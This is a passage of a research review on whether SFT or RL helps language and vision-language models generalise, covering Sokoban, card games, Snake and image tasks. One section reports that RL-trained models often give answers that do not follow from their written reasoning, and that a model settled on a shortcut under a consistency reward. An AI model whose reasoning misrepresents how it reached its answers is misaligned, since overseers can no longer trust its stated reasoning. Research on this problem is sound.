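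During RL, a checking program also commented on each attempt, and the model could try again. RL raised accuracy on the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. A good part of RL's advantage seems to have come from practice at correcting answers.

### New instructions that the model ignores

An accuracy of 1.3% on navigation from text is lower than guessing among a few directions would give. A model that kept answering "north" when the required answers were "left" or "right" would score about that badly, even if it tracked the route correctly.

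*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with text-only models on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles. It solved none when the prompt replaced those commands with numbers, letters or symbols.

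The researchers then built a fake version, in which the prompt listed the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, which showed that it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the list of commands. If part of the prompt is the same in every training example, SFT can minimise the penalty without the model using that part, so the model need not learn to use it.

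To fix this, Lin and colleagues used four random words as the commands in each training example and explained them in the prompt. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, new commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 5 or 7 | Cards, face cards worth 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0 | 19 | 24 | 6 |
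| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 88 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 58 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 67 | 10 | 84 | 80 |

*Success rate in per cent. The columns for new commands and for face cards worth 5 or 7 average the paper's separate scores.*

Varied prompts largely solved the problem of new commands, but they raised the score in the last column by only one point. That column tests the same card rule as Chu and colleagues' experiment, which weakens the researchers' claim that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu reported. The model also had to do unfamiliar arithmetic on this test, because no training example had contained a number above 10, and it improved substantially only with worked reasoning.

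That reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks. The SFT model was therefore copying solutions that RL had helped to find, which complicates the comparison with RL. The result for new Sokoban commands doesn't have this problem, because a search algorithm supplied the bare answers. For every method, the researchers reported the model version with the best average on these same tests, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

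SFT may have failed under Chu's new rules because the model ignored its instructions, but that can't explain why it also failed on red cards and in new cities, where the instructions stayed the same.

### Which examples, and how many?

For changes to the images, the difficulty of the training examples may matter. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, start from a detail of GRPO, a common RL method. The model answers each question several times, here eight, and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO then weights the answer's influence on training by

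A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, A is about 1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and A is 0. RL therefore learns almost nothing from questions that are much too easy or much too hard, whereas SFT trains on all of them.

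Lu and colleagues tested whether the hard questions do harm. They divided labelled photographs into easy, medium and hard ones by the same eight-answer test, then finetuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on equal numbers of each. Training on hard photographs raised accuracy on new photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object from 57.3% to 43.3%. Accuracy on the artistic pictures rose slightly after training on easy photographs, to 59.4%, and on medium ones, to 58.7%. The hard photographs also produced larger changes to the weights. Some photographs may have been classed as hard because they were ambiguous or because the model used a different word for the object, since only an exact match with the label counted.

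The researchers then compared RL with two versions of SFT, one trained on all the examples and one trained without the hard ones. They used four tests that differed from the training data, two on naming objects and two on locating them.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| RL | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT without hard examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

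*Average accuracy over the four tests, in per cent, calculated from the paper's separate scores. The paper prints 62.10 for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.10.*

Filtered SFT did better than RL, which supports the idea that RL's advantage comes partly from the examples it skips. But the first row, which the paper leaves out of this comparison, shows that no method improved the averages by much. On the artistic pictures, all three left the 7B model worse than before, at 49.6%, 51.4% and 55.9%. The methods mostly differed in how much existing ability they damaged. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure this retention instead of new learning. It also notes that the studies differ in how long they trained and whether the SFT examples contained long reasoning, which Chu's did not.

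RL also usually generates many solutions to each problem, while an SFT dataset often contains one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched these numbers in an experiment with text-only models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL when it used one correct solution per problem, but came close when it used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. With about 98,000 incorrect solutions added, SFT matched RL, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps. SFT did better than RL when 10% of the solutions came from a larger model and the rest from the RL-trained one.

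As in Lin's experiment, most of the best training data came from a model already trained with RL. The results show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that SFT could have replaced RL.

Some of RL's apparent gain in general reasoning may be better formatting. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the original model scored 9.2% and one SFT model scored 0.7%. Random guesses in the right format would score higher than 0.7%, so many of the SFT model's replies must have been in the wrong format. RL raised the score to 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and BBH, another test with a very low starting score, account for 5.7 points of RL's ten-point average gain.

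Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in a VLM with 38 billion weights. The developers took a model that had already learned to reason in writing and trained it further on maths, using either SFT or RL. The SFT examples came from their finished RL-trained model.

| | MathVista (maths) | MMMU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.3 | 68.1 |
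| After RL | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| After SFT | 75.9 | 65.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

Copying solutions from an RL-trained model was evidently not enough here. For a test of 900 questions, the 2.7-point fall after SFT is small, but the 9.1-point gap between SFT and RL is not. The report doesn't give the number of solutions used for SFT, which Hou's results suggest is important. During RL, the model made 32 attempts at each problem.

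Lu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found SFT slightly ahead of RL, by 53.9% to 53.1% over six tests. The comparison gave SFT an advantage, because only the SFT model was trained on worked solutions from a much larger model.

RL can also narrow a model's abilities. When Skywork AI switched its RL training from ordinary maths problems to competition problems, the rewards kept rising but accuracy on ordinary problems fell.

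### From Snake to geometry

The most surprising claims of transfer come from training on games. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples on a 10 × 10 board while avoiding a second snake. In the rotation game, it sees two views of an object and decides whether the object has turned 90° or 180° in the plane of the picture. They then tested the model on maths, geometry and CLEVR+, a set of arithmetic questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

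| Training | Maths | Geometry | CLEVR+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 49.1 |
| SFT on Snake | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 | 47.2 |
| RL on Snake, random answers rewarded | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| RL on Snake, described in text only | 48.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 | 59.6 |
| RL on Snake, text and images | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| RL on the rotation game | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 62.6 |

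*Accuracy in per cent. The averages follow from the three scores; the paper prints 49.4 for the row with random answers.*

The row with random answers is a control that most transfer studies lack. That model practised the same game and earned a small reward for using the right format, but its average hardly rose. Practice with the format is therefore not enough to explain the gains, and rewards for correct moves must have contributed.

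Most of what the model learned was not visual, since a version of Snake without pictures produced 10.5 of the 13.2 points of improvement. Results on the rotation game also support this. The original model scored 47.4% on it, where guessing would give 50%, and a model trained on both games still scored only 71.9%. A model this weak at 90° and 180° turns can't have gained 26 points on CLEVR+ mainly by understanding rotation.

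A habit of working through problems carefully in writing seems a more likely cause. The game prompts included advice on how to reason, such as measuring the distance to the nearest apple, and the model's replies grew longer during training. When the researchers removed the advice from the Snake prompts, the average fell from 62.3% to 59.5%. CLEVR+ scores also improve after quite different training, as with MM-Eureka, a version of the same Qwen model that other researchers trained on maths with RL, which scored 79.3%. When a score rises after almost any training, the original score probably understated the model's ability, as in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments with perception tasks.

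A smaller part of the transfer may be specific to each game. Training on Snake helped more with maths questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and training on the rotation game helped more with questions about angles and lengths. A general habit of careful reasoning wouldn't explain that difference.

Xie and colleagues also argue that training on the games prepares a model for geometry better than training on maths does, because their model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points. But MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on one of the two geometry tests and 3.8% on the other, probably because the scoring program rejected the format of its answers on the second test.

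The comparison with SFT has a similar weakness. The game data contain correct moves or angles but no worked reasoning, so SFT presumably trained one model to give short answers while RL trained the other to reason. Lin's results suggest that this difference alone could matter a lot.

*Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that RL on jigsaw puzzles can improve performance on other visual tasks, but that the effect depends on the puzzle setup. It also found that models trained to reason step by step could give final answers without using that reasoning.

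### Right answers that don't follow from the reasoning

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined five models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL. On five tests of spatial relations and counting, these models beat the original Qwen model in only 8 of 25 comparisons. Any gains on other benchmarks didn't reliably carry over to basic spatial questions.

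The researchers then added misleading text, either as a false caption in the prompt or as a false first step in the model's own reasoning. A caption might say, for example, that a picture showed five chairs when it showed a different number. Both changes lowered accuracy substantially, and a short disclaimer such as "I might be wrong" recovered some of the loss. True captions raised accuracy, so the models relied heavily on the text whether or not it matched the image.

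Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each answer agreed with the conclusion of the reasoning before it. They call this agreement *faithfulness*, but note that it doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gives an example in which a model concluded that there was one curtain, then chose the option for two, which was correct.

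The models that best resisted the misleading text were also the most inconsistent. This could be a good sign, because a model that contradicts a false first step may have taken its answer from the image. But the inconsistency also makes the written reasoning a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. For example, in 47 of its 900 answers on MMMU, Skywork-R1V3 wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't see the image, though the image was there. The model got 51.1% of those questions right and 77.3% of the others.

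In their own RL experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that with more training, accuracy rose but the reasoning became less consistent with the final answer. The reward depended on the final answer, so nothing in the training kept the reasoning in line with it. Adding misleading captions to the training data made the models more robust but didn't stop consistency from falling. Rewarding consistency restored it, but combining that reward with the misleading captions made training unstable, and the model sometimes settled on a shortcut.

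The leading commercial models made the same kinds of error less often and were more consistent, so these failures aren't inevitable on this task. Comparing the five open models doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because most were also trained with SFT and all had different training data.

### Which conditions predict transfer?

The finetuning method alone does not reliably predict whether what a model learns will carry over to new material. SFT produced both the best and the worst results in the next table.

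| What changed | From training to test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Squiggles to small mazes | SFT | 34.2% → 99.4% |
| Images | New York to other cities | RL after SFT | 16.7% → 77.8% |
| Images | Photographs to artistic pictures | RL after brief SFT | 57.3% → 51.4% |
| Rule | Fixed commands to new ones | SFT | 0% |
| Rule | Varied commands to new ones | SFT | 88% |
| Task | Towers to pyramids | SFT | no useful gain |
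| Task | Squiggles to unknown faces | SFT | 41.1% → 60.4% |
| Task and modality | Snake in text to questions about images | RL | 49.1% → 59.6% |

*Arrows show accuracy on the test before and after the training.*

A better predictor is whether the training answers depended on what later changed. In the squiggle task, no shape always went with the same letter, so a model had to compare the two images to answer correctly, and the same comparison worked on mazes. In Sokoban, a model could ignore the list of commands without making mistakes when the commands were fixed, but had to read them when they varied. Training on towers may similarly have failed to help with pyramids because no tower required a model to imagine a block missing.

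Including worked reasoning in the finetuning data matters most when the new problems are harder or contain unfamiliar values, at least for text problems. Varying the prompts alone did not improve results on larger Sokoban puzzles and barely improved them when face cards were worth 11 to 13.

A large gain on a distant task is a reason to check what the original model could already do. Before finetuning, Qwen3-VL-2B matched object parts better in writing than it did with direct answers after finetuning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CLEVR+ rose after training on either games or maths. In both cases, the training may have changed how the model answers more than what it can do. Testing the original model with several prompts and training a copy with random rewards would show how much of a gain is new.

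The comparisons between RL and SFT are harder to interpret because RL changes the data as well as the method. It generates many solutions, skips problems that are too hard and often comes with feedback or written reasoning. Hou and colleagues came closest to matching these conditions, but they used only text, and most of their solutions came from a model already trained with RL. None of the VLM studies trained with SFT on as many solutions as RL generated, so we don't know whether more solutions, or more varied ones, would have let SFT succeed on Chu's red cards.
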